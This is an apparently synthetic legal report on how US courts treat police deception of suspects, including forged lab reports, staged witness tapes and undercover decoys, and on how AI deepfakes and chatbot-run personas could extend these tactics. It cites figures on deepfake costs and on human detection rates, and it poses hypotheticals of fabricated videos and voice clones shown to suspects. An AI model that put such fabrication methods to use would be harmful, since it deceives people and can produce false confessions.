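# State use of AI-generated deception in interrogations, stings and influence operations

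## What states may already do when they deceive, and what AI-generated media changes

Governments routinely deceive people, and much of this deception is lawful. In the United States, a detective may falsely tell a suspect that his friend has confessed. A narcotics agent may call a dealer under a false name and ask to buy drugs, and an officer may pose online as a child to see who makes an approach. Armies and intelligence services run social media accounts that appear to belong to ordinary local people, so that readers abroad mistake government messages for local opinion.

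The rules for these practices date from a time when officers spoke, typed or pieced together their lies by hand. Officers can now use synthetic media, meaning images, audio, video or text made or altered by AI. The most worrying kind is the deepfake, which convincingly misrepresents a person or event. How far the old permissions extend to synthetic media is mostly an open question. The permissions described below are American and not universal. Germany's code of criminal procedure, for example, forbids officers to deceive a suspect under questioning.

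### Lying to a suspect

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969). Police arrested Frazier in September 1964, two days after Russell Marleau was killed, and began questioning him at about 5 p.m. He admitted only that he had been with his cousin, Jerry Rawls, on the night in question. The officer then told him, falsely, that police had brought Rawls in and that Rawls had confessed. Frazier still held back, but he began to talk after the officer sympathetically suggested that the victim had started the fight by making homosexual advances. He then stopped and said he had better get a lawyer. The officer replied that he couldn't be in any more trouble than he already was, and continued the questioning. Frazier had signed a confession by 6:45.

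Lawyers and psychologists call the officer's lie a false evidence ploy, in which an interrogator claims or displays incriminating evidence that does not exist. Frazier argued that his confession was involuntary. Under due process, a confession is involuntary if police pressure overbore the suspect's will. Logan's *Deepfakes in Interrogations* (2025) traces the usual wording of the test to *Culombe v. Connecticut* (1961), in which Justice Frankfurter wrote that a confession must come from "an essentially free and unconstrained choice by its maker". Judges consider all the circumstances together, including who the suspect is, how and for how long police held him, and what the officers did.

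In *Culombe*, the U.S. Supreme Court threw out a confession that failed the test. Culombe was an illiterate 33-year-old man with an intellectual disability, and police had questioned him on and off for days. He confessed after the sight of his wife and sick daughter upset him and his wife urged him to tell the truth. The state had a much stronger case for using Frazier's confession. He was a mature man of normal intelligence, he had heard at least part of his rights, and the questioning lasted little more than an hour. Given these facts, the Court held that the lie about Rawls was relevant but "insufficient in our view" to keep the confession out.

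The justices wrote almost nothing else on the subject. They did not explain why they gave the lie so little weight, or what sort of lie would deserve more. Lower courts have mostly read the silence as permission. Logan collects decisions that accepted false claims about fingerprints, DNA, surveillance video and satellite pictures of a suspect's car. Some of the judges called the police conduct "reprehensible" or "deplorable" and admitted the confession anyway. Most courts have also accepted fabricated objects and documents, although appeals courts in *State v. Cayward* and *State v. Patton* refused to accept a forged laboratory report and a staged witness tape. The test gives officers very little guidance in advance. Judge Richard Posner, whom Logan quotes, thought courts do not take the free-choice formula seriously, since few choices made in custody are free in any ordinary sense.

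A false confession can also pass the test. Healy's *Designed Deceit* retells the case of Martin Tankleff, who was seventeen when he found his mother dead and his father unconscious. During a hostile interview, a detective left the room and, using only a telephone, staged a call loudly enough for Tankleff to overhear. He then told Tankleff that his father had come out of his coma and accused him. The father never woke. Tankleff asked whether he could have blacked out and done it, and then described the killings. The New York courts upheld his conviction, and a federal appeals court found the confession voluntary. He was exonerated in 2008, after evidence surfaced against other people.

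The *Miranda* warnings do not require officers to be truthful about the evidence. *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) requires officers to tell a suspect in custody that he may stay silent and may have a lawyer, and to stop questioning him if he asks for one. It also treats a waiver of these rights as invalid if police tricked the suspect into giving it. Once he has properly waived them, the only real check on lies about the evidence is whether his confession was voluntary. Frazier's trial came too early for *Miranda* to apply. The U.S. Supreme Court remarked that it might have agreed with him about the lawyer if *Miranda* had applied, but gave no such hint about the lie. Suspects commonly waive their rights, and according to Logan the innocent are especially likely to, perhaps because they think they have nothing to hide.

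### Decoys, informers and entrapment

A suspect under interrogation knows he is talking to the police. The target of an undercover operation does not, yet the courts have been, if anything, more permissive about this kind of deception. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Lewis v. United States* (1966), a federal agent named Edward Cass telephoned Lewis, called himself "Jimmy the Pollack", and said a mutual friend had mentioned marijuana. Lewis invited him to his home, where Cass bought marijuana twice. The Court held that the government may conceal the identity of its agents and use decoys, meaning invented people, or officers posing as them, whom targets may approach. The same principle applies when the agent makes the approach, as Cass did. The Court reasoned that many crimes have no victim who will complain, so police could hardly detect them otherwise. But an agent invited into a home this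 way may only do the business he came for and may not conduct a general search.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), decided the same day, extended the idea from strangers to friends. Edward Partin, a local Teamsters official who faced criminal charges, spent weeks in and around the hotel suite of the union's president, Jimmy Hoffa, during Hoffa's trial. He reported to a federal agent on plans to bribe the jury. His wife later received four payments of $300 from government funds, and the charges against him were dropped or not actively pursued. The Court held that the Constitution did not protect Hoffa's "misplaced confidence" in Partin. It quoted an earlier dissent, which treated being "deceived as to the identity of one with whom one deals" as a risk that people probably cannot avoid if they live among others.

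Chief Justice Warren wrote the opinion in *Lewis* and dissented in *Hoffa*. He saw nothing wrong with an agent buying from a man he had reason to think was a dealer, but he thought it offensive to the fair administration of justice for the government to help an informer out of jail and then pay him to exploit a friendship. AI systems that can keep up a deception indefinitely will make Warren's distinction between a brief pretence and a cultivated relationship harder to maintain.

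A decoy's target can also plead entrapment, meaning that the state induced a crime he was not already disposed to commit. American courts use two tests for entrapment. Federal courts and most states use a subjective test. If officers induced the crime, the prosecution must prove that the defendant was ready to commit it before they approached him. In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), an informer met a man at a doctor's office where both were apparently seeking a cure for addiction, and repeatedly pleaded with him for a source of narcotics until he gave in. The Supreme Court found entrapment, as it did in *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), where the government had targeted the defendant by mail for more than two years.

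A minority of states, including California, use an objective test for entrapment, under which the court disregards the defendant's character and asks whether the police conduct would probably have led a normally law-abiding person to commit the crime. If a habitual dealer sells only after three weeks of begging and flattery, his record will probably defeat an entrapment defense in federal court, but in California the begging and flattery may get him acquitted.

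### Campaigns aimed at a foreign public

A covert influence operation is a campaign to change what an audience believes or does while hiding who runs it. The message may be false, slanted or true. Such operations are much older than AI. In 1983 an Indian newspaper, the *Patriot*, printed an anonymous letter claiming that the American military had created the AIDS virus, a story that historians trace to the Soviet KGB. Online operations use personas, which are false identities with their own profiles, histories and ways of speaking.

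In practice, influence operations differ from the police cases because they normally lead to no trial. A suspect can ask a judge to exclude his confession, and a defendant can plead entrapment. A reader abroad who trusted a fake account has no proceeding in which to complain and will usually never find out that it was fake. The limits that exist come from the sponsoring state's own law, such as the American statute on covert action, and from platforms that find and remove the accounts.

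### What AI changes

The largest change is the fall in cost. Logan points out that police once had to splice and doctor recordings to produce anything remotely realistic. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) generated five-second videos of one person speaking, as in a press statement or webcam message, and recorded the computing time. With freely available models, a clip took between 3 and 33 minutes on one high-end chip, and 1,626 clips took about 440 chip-hours. At a rental price of a few dollars an hour, each clip would cost roughly a dollar.

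The fastest of those models also produced the clips that were hardest to detect. It needed only a single still frame of a real person, and viewers identified its clips as fake only 25.2% of the time, about as often as they mistook genuine clips for fakes (24.0%). The 25.2% figure is based on only 107 answers, and other generators' clips were easier to detect. For example, viewers caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine, a commercial system.

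Results for other media vary a good deal. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, mixed genuine photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes (dented cars, spoiled food, receipts) with AI-made counterparts. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which listeners judged recordings from 138 speech systems. People did better in a smaller video study, *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026). Random guessing would score 50% in each of the last two columns.

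| Study | Material | People | Fakes caught | Genuine items accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | Silent five-second clips of a speaker | about 118 | 52.6% | 76.0% |
| Tan and colleagues | Photographs of goods, damage and receipts | 136 | 65.4% | 64.2% |
| Müller and Choong | Recorded speech in English | 1,768 | 71.2% | 64.1% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Videos | 195 | 72% | 79% |

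The averages somewhat overstate people's ability to spot fakes, because they include output from weak generators that no competent forger would choose. Against the two strongest image models, participants in Tan and colleagues' study caught 48.5% and 51.0% of the fakes, about the rate expected from guessing. Listeners caught 61.3% of the voices from commercial systems. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 users scored 54% on a deliberately difficult set of portraits. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine earlier studies of fake faces, in which untrained people often performed near chance. People also don't know when they are wrong. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, the average confidence rating was 3.57 for genuine videos and 3.56 for deepfakes, though accuracy was lower on the deepfakes.

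In the voice study, listeners were about as good at catching fakes as a comparable group had been in 2021, but accuracy on genuine recordings was 64.1%, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong interpret this as growing distrust of real speech. The listeners chose to take part and skewed young, so the size of the drop may differ among the general public. If the public has also become more distrustful, suspects will be more likely than before to disbelieve genuine recordings that detectives play them.

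Unlike suspects, the participants in these experiments knew that their task was to tell real from fake. Logan adds that people commonly believe police are not allowed to lie about evidence, let alone manufacture it. Both points suggest that suspects would do worse than the participants in the table. But a suspect may know things that a laboratory volunteer doesn't. A sober man who sees himself on video in a shop he has never entered has a strong reason to call it fake. He loses that advantage if he was drunk, or if hours of questioning have made him doubt his own memory, as happened to Tankleff. In one hypothetical case that Healy describes, police show a man who passed out on the night of a murder a fabricated video of himself cutting the victim's throat in a bar. The targets of decoys and influence operations usually have no private knowledge to check a persona against, so the laboratory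 figures are probably a fair guide to their ability to spot fakes, or an overestimate of it.

AI also lets police imitate a particular person. The officer who questioned Frazier could only say that Rawls had confessed. In another of the hypotheticals, police take the real recording of one conspirator's interview, alter his voice and lips so that he names his friend as the planner and the gunman, and show the friend the result. Under *Frazier* the lie is the same, but the suspect loses most of his ordinary reasons to doubt it, such as that the officer may be bluffing or that his friend wouldn't say that.

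A recent Arizona case suggests that an AI-generated likeness can strongly influence people even when everyone knows it isn't real. The family of a man shot dead at a traffic light made an AI video in which he appeared to forgive his killer. According to *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026), the trial judge praised the video, treated the forgiveness as an expression of the victim's heart, and imposed a sentence of ten and a half years. The Arizona Court of Appeals vacated that sentence in September 2026. The video had presented words imagined by the victim's sister as the victim's own. The court held that disclosing the use of AI did not cure this problem, and a suspect deceived with such a video would get no disclosure.

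Scale matters most for decoys and influence work. Cass had to make his own calls and visit Lewis's home twice to buy eleven bags of marijuana, and Partin spent weeks in hotel lobbies. The time required limited this kind of deception more than any court did. A language model can write the replies in many chats at once and keep each persona's story consistent, leaving the officer to supervise. Good figures are lacking on how many conversations one officer can properly supervise, and the answer depends on whether anyone has to read the transcripts before an arrest.

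The reasoning in the undercover cases fits awkwardly with deception on that scale. The U.S. Supreme Court called a false friend an ordinary risk of human society, which made sense when false friends were expensive. Warren approved the *Lewis* purchase because the agent had reason to suspect Lewis, but when software approaches thousands of strangers, there is no such reason to suspect most of them. Entrapment law will not address this, because courts apply it to one defendant at a time and the people who turned the persona down never become defendants. Automated decoys have one advantage over Partin, whose honesty the defence attacked for a week in cross-examination, because they can leave a complete record of who suggested what.

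### Whether police have used a deepfake in an interrogation

Logan found no reported case of AI-generated deception in an interrogation as of April 2025, though he expected one before long. Two dissenting justices of the Kansas Supreme Court had made the same prediction in 2024, in a case about a lie concerning a voice stress machine. News coverage had still not revealed one by early December 2026. The closest is a British allegation. *British police officer accused of using AI to fabricate evidence* (Beschizza, 2026) relays a BBC report that a Derbyshire officer is under criminal investigation over claims of fabricating evidence with AI, but the report does not describe an interrogation.

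The lack of cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because a ploy becomes public mainly when a defendant challenges his confession in court, and most defendants plead guilty before that point. Logan notes that the rules on what prosecutors must disclose during plea bargaining typically keep suspects from learning that police deceived them. A man who confessed after watching a convincing fake video and then pleaded guilty might still believe the video was real.

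## Forged lab reports and a staged witness tape: how US courts have ruled

No reported American case concerns a deepfake shown to a suspect, so the closest precedents involve evidence that police forged without AI. Officers have typed false laboratory reports, staged a witness interview on tape and drawn a fake eyewitness sketch. These are false evidence ploys like the lie in *Frazier*, except that the suspect can see or hear the supposed evidence. Judges disagree about how much that difference matters.

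### Two false reports in Florida

In 1988 police in Florida suspected nineteen-year-old Paul Cayward of sexually assaulting and smothering his five-year-old niece, but thought they had too little evidence to charge him. With the knowledge of the state attorney's office, they made two false scientific reports, one on stationery of the state's law enforcement department and the other on stationery of Life Codes, a private testing company. According to the reports, semen on the child's underwear came from Cayward.

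Cayward came to the interview voluntarily and waived his *Miranda* rights. After he repeatedly denied involvement, the officers showed him the reports and explained what they meant. At the end of the roughly two-hour interview, he asked what would happen next. An investigator told him the case was going to a grand jury and indicated that the state would seek the death penalty. Cayward then admitted his involvement. The trial judge excluded everything he had said after learning of the reports, and the state appealed.

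In *State v. Cayward* (1989), Acting Chief Judge Scheb upheld that decision for a unanimous panel of three. He accepted that a police lie alone does not make a confession involuntary, and he admitted that it was hard to distinguish forged paper from the worst spoken lies "purely on legal grounds". He still drew what he hoped would be a "bright line" by letting police lie aloud about the evidence but barring them from manufacturing documents. This is a per se rule, meaning that the tactic is unlawful whatever the circumstances.

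Scheb suggested, without citing research, that a suspect might be more impressed by an official-looking report than by an officer's remark that a test had implicated him, because a document seems more permanent and reliable. He was more confident about what people expect of the police. A suspect who has heard his rights knows that officers want to confirm their suspicions, and he expects them to make assertions and hold things back to see how he reacts, but neither he nor the public expects them to forge evidence. Scheb compared such forgery to the conduct of magistrates in earlier centuries who helped sovereigns frame their political rivals.

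Much of Scheb's opinion is about what could happen to a forged document after the interview. Police departments run thousands of investigations, and years may pass before a trial. By then the officers who made the forgery may have left, died or forgotten about it. Photocopies end up in different filing systems, so marking or destroying one copy leaves the others in place. Journalists might obtain the report under Florida's public records law. It might even reach a jury as real evidence, because Florida's evidence code accepted documents that appeared to come from a state agency without requiring further proof of authenticity, and one of the two forgeries could have qualified. Scheb also feared that police would forge warrants and judgments, and that the public would lose respect for them.

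Most of these reasons against the forgery would hold even if it had no effect on Cayward, and its effect is uncertain, since the talk of execution came between the reports and the confession. This is the ruling's weak point, because the due process test for confessions concerns the suspect's will, not police record-keeping. The ruling also comes from an intermediate court. Scheb's panel referred the question to the Florida Supreme Court, which dismissed the review in 1990.

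### A sergeant plays the witness

In August 1998 police in Camden, New Jersey, found Gloria Deen Hoke shot dead in an alley. They arrested Ronald Patton that evening on a weapons charge and held him for nineteen hours before questioning him. Meanwhile two investigators recorded an interview with a sergeant, Harry Glemser, who posed as an eyewitness, a drug dealer hoping for help with his own charges. Glemser said he heard seven to nine shots and saw a man known as "Physical" chase the victim, and then picked out Patton's photograph. The investigators included true details to make the tape convincing, such as Patton's street name and a restraining order that a woman had obtained against him.

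Patton told investigators he had been at his girlfriend's house. When they played him the tape, he asked, with an obscenity, who the speaker was, and then confessed. The session took less than an hour. He later claimed he had been suffering from heroin withdrawal, and a jail form recorded vomiting and chills. The trial judge rejected the claim, admitted the confession and praised the tape as "an astute decision by experienced investigators".

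The prosecution then played the tape to the jury, openly saying that police had made it and offering it as proof that the confession was voluntary. The defence had no good way to respond. If Patton's lawyer asked about the restraining order, the investigator would presumably have confirmed that it was real, but silence left jurors free to infer that a tape designed to convince Patton must contain a good deal of truth. The jurors also heard the whole prosecution theory from a witness who did not exist. They convicted Patton of murder.

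In *State v. Patton* (2003), Judge Carchman reversed the conviction and ordered a new trial. He observed that in most of the cases that had allowed police trickery, the falsehood came from the officer's own "voice", whereas a forged report or tape seems to come from someone else. This probably matters because a suspect can discount a detective's claim as the sort of thing detectives say, but a laboratory or a stranger has no obvious reason to lie to him. Carchman also noted that the leading American interrogation manual, by Fred Inbau and colleagues, drew a similar line. It recommended lying about evidence and using props such as a case folder full of blank paper, but it cited *Cayward* in warning investigators not to forge documents that appear to come from an official source.

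Carchman worded his per se rule more narrowly than Scheb had, limiting it to evidence that police fabricate to obtain a confession and that the prosecution then uses at trial. A careful prosecutor could have concluded that police were free to make such tapes as long as no jury heard them.

Tatiana Chirokovskcic was the housekeeper of John Dudowicz, a New Jersey man with cerebral palsy whose sister found him dead in his basement in September 2001. Police found bloodstained rubber gloves near the body. A genuine laboratory report identified the blood on the outside of one glove as his, but the laboratory could not rule out Dudowicz, the housekeeper or an unidentified third person as a source of the DNA inside. Detective Robert Bava wrote a fake second report stating that the DNA inside was definitely Chirokovskcic's and that both samples had reached the glove at about 5 a.m. on August 30. He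 testified that he wanted what most people would take for "irrefutable scientific proof" that she had been there. Chirokovskcic continued to deny the killing, but she admitted that she had been in the house on August 30, had found the body and had touched it while wearing the gloves.

In *State of New Jersey v. Tatiana Chirokovskcic*, Judge Hoens (2004) upheld the exclusion of these statements even though the case had not yet gone to trial and no jury had seen the report. Hoens read *Patton* as a general bar on fabricated tangible evidence. She added that the rule was not new, since New Jersey courts had never approved the practice.

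The housekeeper's admissions fitted both the time Bava had invented and the DNA the laboratory had actually found. A court cannot tell from her statement alone whether they were true or whether she made up an innocent story to fit a fact she thought was scientifically proven.

### Kentucky's presumption

James Anthony Gray's parents were shot dead in their Kentucky home in 2007. About six months later, sheriff's investigators called him in, ostensibly to discuss missing wills. After he waived his rights, they surrounded him with photographs of the crime scene and put a piece of pecan pie and a Pepsi on the table to recreate the scene. They switched off the camera and questioned him for five and a half hours. They later admitted falsely telling him that they had found his parents' blood on his clothes and that an eyewitness and a video placed him at the scene. They also showed him a forged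 state police report linking his parents' DNA to his vehicle. Gray also alleged that an officer had relayed a judge's threat of the death penalty, but the trial court found that this never happened. When the camera came back on, he confessed. He told the investigators that he had no memory of the killings and still didn't believe he had done it, but "with the evidence I must have".

Chief Justice Minton (2016), in *James Anthony Gray v. Commonwealth of Kentucky*, held that the trial court should have excluded Gray's confession, and ordered a new trial. Kentucky judges consider whether the police conduct was objectively coercive, whether it overwhelmed the suspect's will, and whether it was the "crucial motivating factor" in his confession. Minton would not call forged documents coercive in every case, though he thought they came "dangerously close". Instead he adopted a rebuttable presumption.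 Once a defendant shows that police used falsified documents to induce his confession, the tactic is treated as unlawful unless the state proves that the documents did not overwhelm his will and were not a critical factor in his decision to confess.

To explain how a forgery could do this, Minton used the "Rational Choice Model", which Gray's brief had cited from an article by the legal scholar Miriam Gohara. On this theory, a suspect who faces a mass of evidence confesses because he expects to be convicted whatever he says, and confessing seems the better option. Minton thought a document containing DNA evidence could easily make an ordinary defendant feel that it was futile to maintain his innocence. An innocent man who believed the report could reason the same way. The theory doesn't quite fit Gray's own words, though. He sounds more like someone who had come to doubt his own memory because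 of the evidence than someone who had weighed his options.

The prosecution argued that the report was too crude to have fooled Gray, since "DNA" was not capitalised and the text was off-centre. Minton replied that Gray was a mechanic with limited education, and that courts should not expect citizens to distrust what officers show them. Prosecutors will seldom be able to make this argument about a forgery made with current AI tools, which can produce a clean report in seconds.

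It is hard to predict how the presumption would work in a milder case. Gray heard many lies over many hours with the camera off, and Minton wrote that no single factor had decided the matter. A short, fully recorded interview with one forged page would be a better test. Strong independent evidence of guilt would not help the state rebut the presumption, because the issue is what caused the confession. According to the prosecution's evidence, Gray had also described the shootings in detail to a fellow prisoner, but Minton considered this only later, when he asked whether the trial court's error had been harmless. He decided that it had not been, partly because the jury at Gray's first trial had deadlocked.

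### The argument that paper makes no difference

Courts in Nevada, Virginia, Maryland and South Carolina have admitted confessions that followed forged evidence. They reason that a confession's voluntariness depends on whether police pressure overbore the suspect's will, and that a suspect who believes a lie is under the same pressure whether it is spoken or forged on paper. In *Sheriff v. Bessey* (1996), Justice Shearing called the line Florida draws between the two "a distinction without a real difference".

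Nevada police questioned Kevin Bessey about a fourteen-year-old girl's allegation of sexual assault. He denied any sexual contact until an officer asked why his semen was on a couch and produced a false laboratory report, although the real test had been negative.

Shearing relied on a rule from the Hawaii Supreme Court's *State v. Kelekolio* (1993), which separates lies about the crime from lies about other things. A false claim to have the suspect's fingerprints is "intrinsic" to the facts of the offence, and judges weigh it along with all the other circumstances in deciding whether the confession was voluntary. "Extrinsic" lies include falsely warning a suspect that he will lose his children unless he confesses, or promising him salvation if he does. An extrinsic lie that could easily produce an untrue statement makes the confession involuntary without further inquiry.

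The reasoning is that a lie about evidence keeps the suspect focused on relevant considerations. Shearing quoted a federal appeals court, which had held that such a lie leads a man to consider only his own beliefs about his guilt, his sense of right and wrong, and the likelihood that police have enough valid evidence against him. By this logic, a guilty man may decide that he has been caught, while an innocent man knows that the police must be mistaken.

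Shearing and Minton both treat the suspect as a rational chooser. Shearing thinks a suspect shown false evidence still chooses rationally, and therefore freely, while Minton thinks such evidence can make confessing the rational choice whether or not the suspect committed the crime. Which of them is right depends on how innocent people respond to false evidence. Shearing simply asserted that nothing about the report would have produced a false confession, but psychologists have tested such responses in the laboratory.

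Shearing also thought the courts could keep forged documents out of evidence. Her example was *United States v. Khoury* (1990), a drug case in which federal agents had planted a fictitious report in their own computer network to catch someone with unauthorised access. When the defendants demanded the report as withheld evidence, the government explained that it was fake, and Shearing took this as proof that the system works. Justice Rose, dissenting, drew the opposite conclusion. He seems to have the stronger argument, because the forged report disrupted a real prosecution. The appeals court had only unsworn and mostly hearsay statements to go on, so it sent the case back for a hearing.

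*Bessey* is a weaker precedent than its language suggests. Only one other justice joined Shearing's opinion, a third agreed with the result alone, and two dissented. Bessey had also used the wrong procedure, which was enough to rule against him. Rose, dissenting, would have let police lie orally and use props, but would have barred false laboratory tests, witness statements and "doctored photographs". He added that the police apparently had no DNA sample from Bessey to compare with anything. Even a guilty suspect who understood this would have known that the report was false.

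The judges in the Virginia case had more persuasive facts before them. Charles Arthur, a sailor, was suspected of beating his girlfriend, Catherine Benson, to death in the house where she worked. Police left "dummy" reports where he could read them, matching his fingerprint to a cigarette lighter and his hair to a drop of blood at the scene. He kept denying he had been there, and broke down only when a detective told him the police believed he had loved Benson and that her family wanted to know why it had happened. He later wrote her parents a letter of apology while alone in the room.

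Judge Hodges (1997), in *Charles Aaron Arthur v. Commonwealth of Virginia*, noted that Arthur was of normal intelligence, had left several earlier interviews without incriminating himself, and had received no threats or promises. The police had also kept the forgeries in a separate file, which partly addresses Scheb's worry about stray copies. Hodges quoted an earlier Virginia ruling that police lies may well damage respect for the law, but that this is not the test for whether a confession was involuntary.

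In a Maryland case, a suspect began to talk after a spoken lie, though forged writing had failed to move him. Leroy Lincoln Jr. was a suspect in the killing of his father, which had gone unsolved for years. A detective wrote false statements on the backs of photographs to make them look as if they came from Lincoln's alleged accomplice and a former girlfriend. Lincoln kept denying everything, and his demeanour did not change. The detective then played him excerpts from a genuine recording of his mother, which did not incriminate him, and falsely told him that she had confessed and named him. According to the detective, Lincoln's shoulders slumped and he began to talk. The jury acquitted him of murder but convicted him of conspiracy, and Judge Eyler (2005), in *Leroy Lincoln, Jr. v. State of Maryland*, upheld the use of his statement. The genuine recording probably made the lie more convincing,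 and police with a voice-cloning tool could now make the mother appear to confess on the tape itself.

In *State v. Von Dohlen* (1996), the South Carolina Supreme Court affirmed a death sentence for a murder during an armed robbery. According to Carchman, officers drew the suspect while watching him through a one-way mirror, then presented the drawing to him as a composite sketch based on an eyewitness's description. The court called this "reprehensible" but found that it had not overborne his will, because he did not confess until an hour and a half later. Chief Justice Finney dissented, writing that wherever the line between acceptable and unacceptable deception lies, "there can be no question that it has been crossed here". A dissenter in *State v. Register*, another South Carolina case from 1996, repeated his words.

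The judges in Virginia and South Carolina gave weight to the delay between the forgery and the confession, as if the delay showed that the forgery had not caused the confession. That inference is doubtful, because a suspect may deny everything at first, spend an hour believing that the police can already convict him, and then respond to sympathy or an appeal to family that would not have moved him before. Cayward did not confess immediately either. If courts give much weight to delay, police can show the suspect the fake early in the interview and wait.

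### Mislabelled videotapes and combined pressure

The highest courts of Massachusetts and Hawaii have thrown out confessions without relying on a distinction between spoken and tangible lies. In *Commonwealth v. DiGiambattista* (2004), Massachusetts officers told a man suspected of burning down a house that a camera had caught him, and showed him videotapes labelled to fit the story, though they had no footage to play. They also suggested that the fire was understandable and hinted at leniency. The court held that the state had not proved the confession voluntary. The tapes alone were not enough, but together with the hints they could persuade an innocent man that conviction was certain and that confessing would have only minor consequences. Minton later described a similar calculation.

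The court also ruled that when police fail to record an interrogation in custody, the defendant may ask the judge to tell jurors to weigh his alleged statement with great caution. When police use forged evidence, a recording lets a judge see exactly what the suspect saw.

In *State v. Baker* (2020), the Hawaii Supreme Court found a confession involuntary because of the combined effect of a detective's tactics, which included false claims about physical evidence. A lie about evidence is only one circumstance among others under *Kelekolio*, but it can carry great weight.

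### The same lie told in three ways

In *State v. Garrett* (2024), a majority of the Kansas Supreme Court accepted a police lie about the scientific reliability of a voice stress machine. Justice Rosen, joined by Justice Wall, dissented, fearing that police would soon be "creating fabricated images of a detainee at the scene of the crime", as Logan reports. The case did not raise the question of how courts should treat such images, so the answer has to come from older cases.

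Suppose police suspect a man of robbing a petrol station. He is thirty, sober and of normal intelligence. He waives his rights, and a detective questions him on camera for an hour without threats or promises. The detective has no footage of the robbery but wants the man to believe that a security camera filmed him at the counter. The detective could tell him so, show him a forged state laboratory report identifying him from the footage, or play him a forty-second AI-generated clip of him pointing a gun at the cashier. In each case the man confesses ten minutes later, and the prosecution does not use the forgery at trial. The outcomes below are predictions based on the reasoning in the opinions.

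| Where the case arises | Spoken claim | Forged report | AI-generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, under *Cayward* | Confession probably admitted | Excluded | Probably excluded |
| New Jersey, under *Patton* and *Chirokovskcic* | Probably admitted | Excluded | Almost certainly excluded |
| Kentucky, under *Gray* | Probably admitted | Presumed involuntary unless the state proves otherwise | Probably the same |
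| Nevada, Virginia, Maryland and South Carolina | Probably admitted | Probably admitted | Uncertain |

It is easiest to predict how New Jersey courts would treat a fabricated video, because the tape in *Patton* was a staged recording of a person who did not exist. In Florida, Scheb wrote mainly about documents, but he also condemned false "physical evidence", and his worries about copying and misfiling apply at least as strongly to a video file. In Kentucky, Minton's presumption covers "falsified documents", especially those that misrepresent scientific evidence, so a prosecutor could argue that a video is neither a document nor scientific evidence. That argument is weak, because the presumption rests on the power of apparently conclusive proof, and few kinds of proof would seem more conclusive to a suspect than footage of himself.

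The other four states are the hardest to predict. Their judges would ask whether the clip overbore this particular man's will. The details of the interview favour the state, but the quick confession favours the defence, because the prosecution cannot point to an hour's delay as the state did in South Carolina. A Nevada judge who followed Shearing would ask whether the clip was likely to produce a false confession, and the prosecution would reply that a sober man knows whether he has robbed a petrol station. Logan considers a similar pair of suspects. One hears that his partner has implicated him, and the other watches a deepfake of the partner doing so. Logan concludes that under current law the first confession is voluntary and the second is "maybe" voluntary.

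A live telephone call would be harder to classify than any of these. Police could now go further than the detective in the Tankleff case and let a suspect talk to a clone of his partner's voice that answers his questions and urges him to confess. If nobody recorded the call, there would be no forged document to misfile or leak, and most of Scheb's practical objections would no longer apply. Carchman's point about the officer's "voice" would still apply, because the suspect would think he was talking to someone other than the police. A Florida detective would therefore have a better legal argument for the call than for a forged report, even though the call might well be more persuasive.

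## Police fabrications that reached court: Virginia Beach, R v Gibson and Derbyshire

In *Cayward*, Judge Scheb warned that a forged report might be kept after the interview and end up before a judge. This later happened in Virginia Beach, where police forged certificates from the state crime laboratory, without AI, to show to suspects. One of the forgeries became evidence at a bail hearing.

Two English matters from 2026 do involve AI. In *R v Jerome Gibson*, a police officer used a chatbot to write a victim's statement for a sentencing judge. In Derbyshire, police are investigating an officer over material allegedly made with AI in several cases. Neither concerns deceiving a suspect, but both are relevant to how courts discover that something in a case file is not what it seems.

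### Five forged certificates

Between March 2016 and February 2020, Virginia Beach police officers forged at least five certificates of analysis, the state Department of Forensic Science's formal reports of test results. The forgeries usually linked a suspect's DNA to the crime, according to the public broadcaster WHRO, and officers used them to press suspects to confess or cooperate. Some carried the signature of an invented laboratory employee.

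The Independent News' *After review of interrogation tactics, Glass bill would ban ruses* (2022) includes a picture of part of a false certificate that had been in a Virginia Beach court file since 2020. A judge at a bail hearing decides quickly whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail, often on papers that nobody has yet checked, and a DNA match would count heavily against release.

In April 2021 an assistant commonwealth's attorney (a local prosecutor) asked the laboratory for a certified copy of one of the documents. Prosecutors need certified copies for trial because the laboratory has to vouch for its own results. The laboratory replied that it had not created the document and knew nothing about it. A genuine certificate has a matching record at the laboratory and this one had none, so the forgery could be discovered without anyone noticing something odd about the paper. If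 the defendant had pleaded guilty early, as most do, the prosecutor might never have asked for a certified copy.

*Outgoing AG says VBPD used phony documents to get confessions*, in The Independent News, quotes a statement giving the police department's own account. The laboratory and the state's public safety secretary alerted the police chief, Paul Neudigate, who prohibited "inauthentic replica documents" two days after learning of the practice. The department then looked at about 9,600 investigative cases and found five forgeries. The state attorney general's office saw no reason to believe there were more.

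Five cases in 9,600 is about one in 1,900, which supports the department's description of the tactic as rare. But a search of case files can only find forgeries that somebody kept or mentioned in writing, so the reviewers would probably have missed a certificate that a detective shredded after the interview.

The city replied that the tactic was legal, and it had a reasonable argument. Bacon's Rebellion, a Virginia politics blog, cited the case of Charles Arthur, in which the court refused to distinguish spoken lies from forged laboratory reports. But the police in that case had kept their forgeries in a separate file. *Arthur* concerned only whether a confession was voluntary, so it doesn't support putting a forged certificate before a judge. Nobody appears to have shown that the Virginia Beach officers intended a judge to see one.

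Mark Herring, the attorney general, called the practice "extremely troubling and potentially unconstitutional", but the agreement he announced in January 2022, nine months after the discovery, was mild. It required the department to give every officer a copy of Neudigate's order, have each one acknowledge it, and report any future incident to the attorney general, though not to the public. The agreement did not address discipline, and the city admitted no illegal conduct. Herring's office promised to contact people whose cases had involved the forgeries.

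### A statute that protects only children

That same month Jackie Glass, a member of Virginia's House of Delegates, proposed a wider rule. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1281* (2022) would have banned officers from using forged documents on anyone they questioned in custody. The law that eventually passed, listed in VPAP's *HB2692* (2025) with Glass again as chief sponsor, protects only children.

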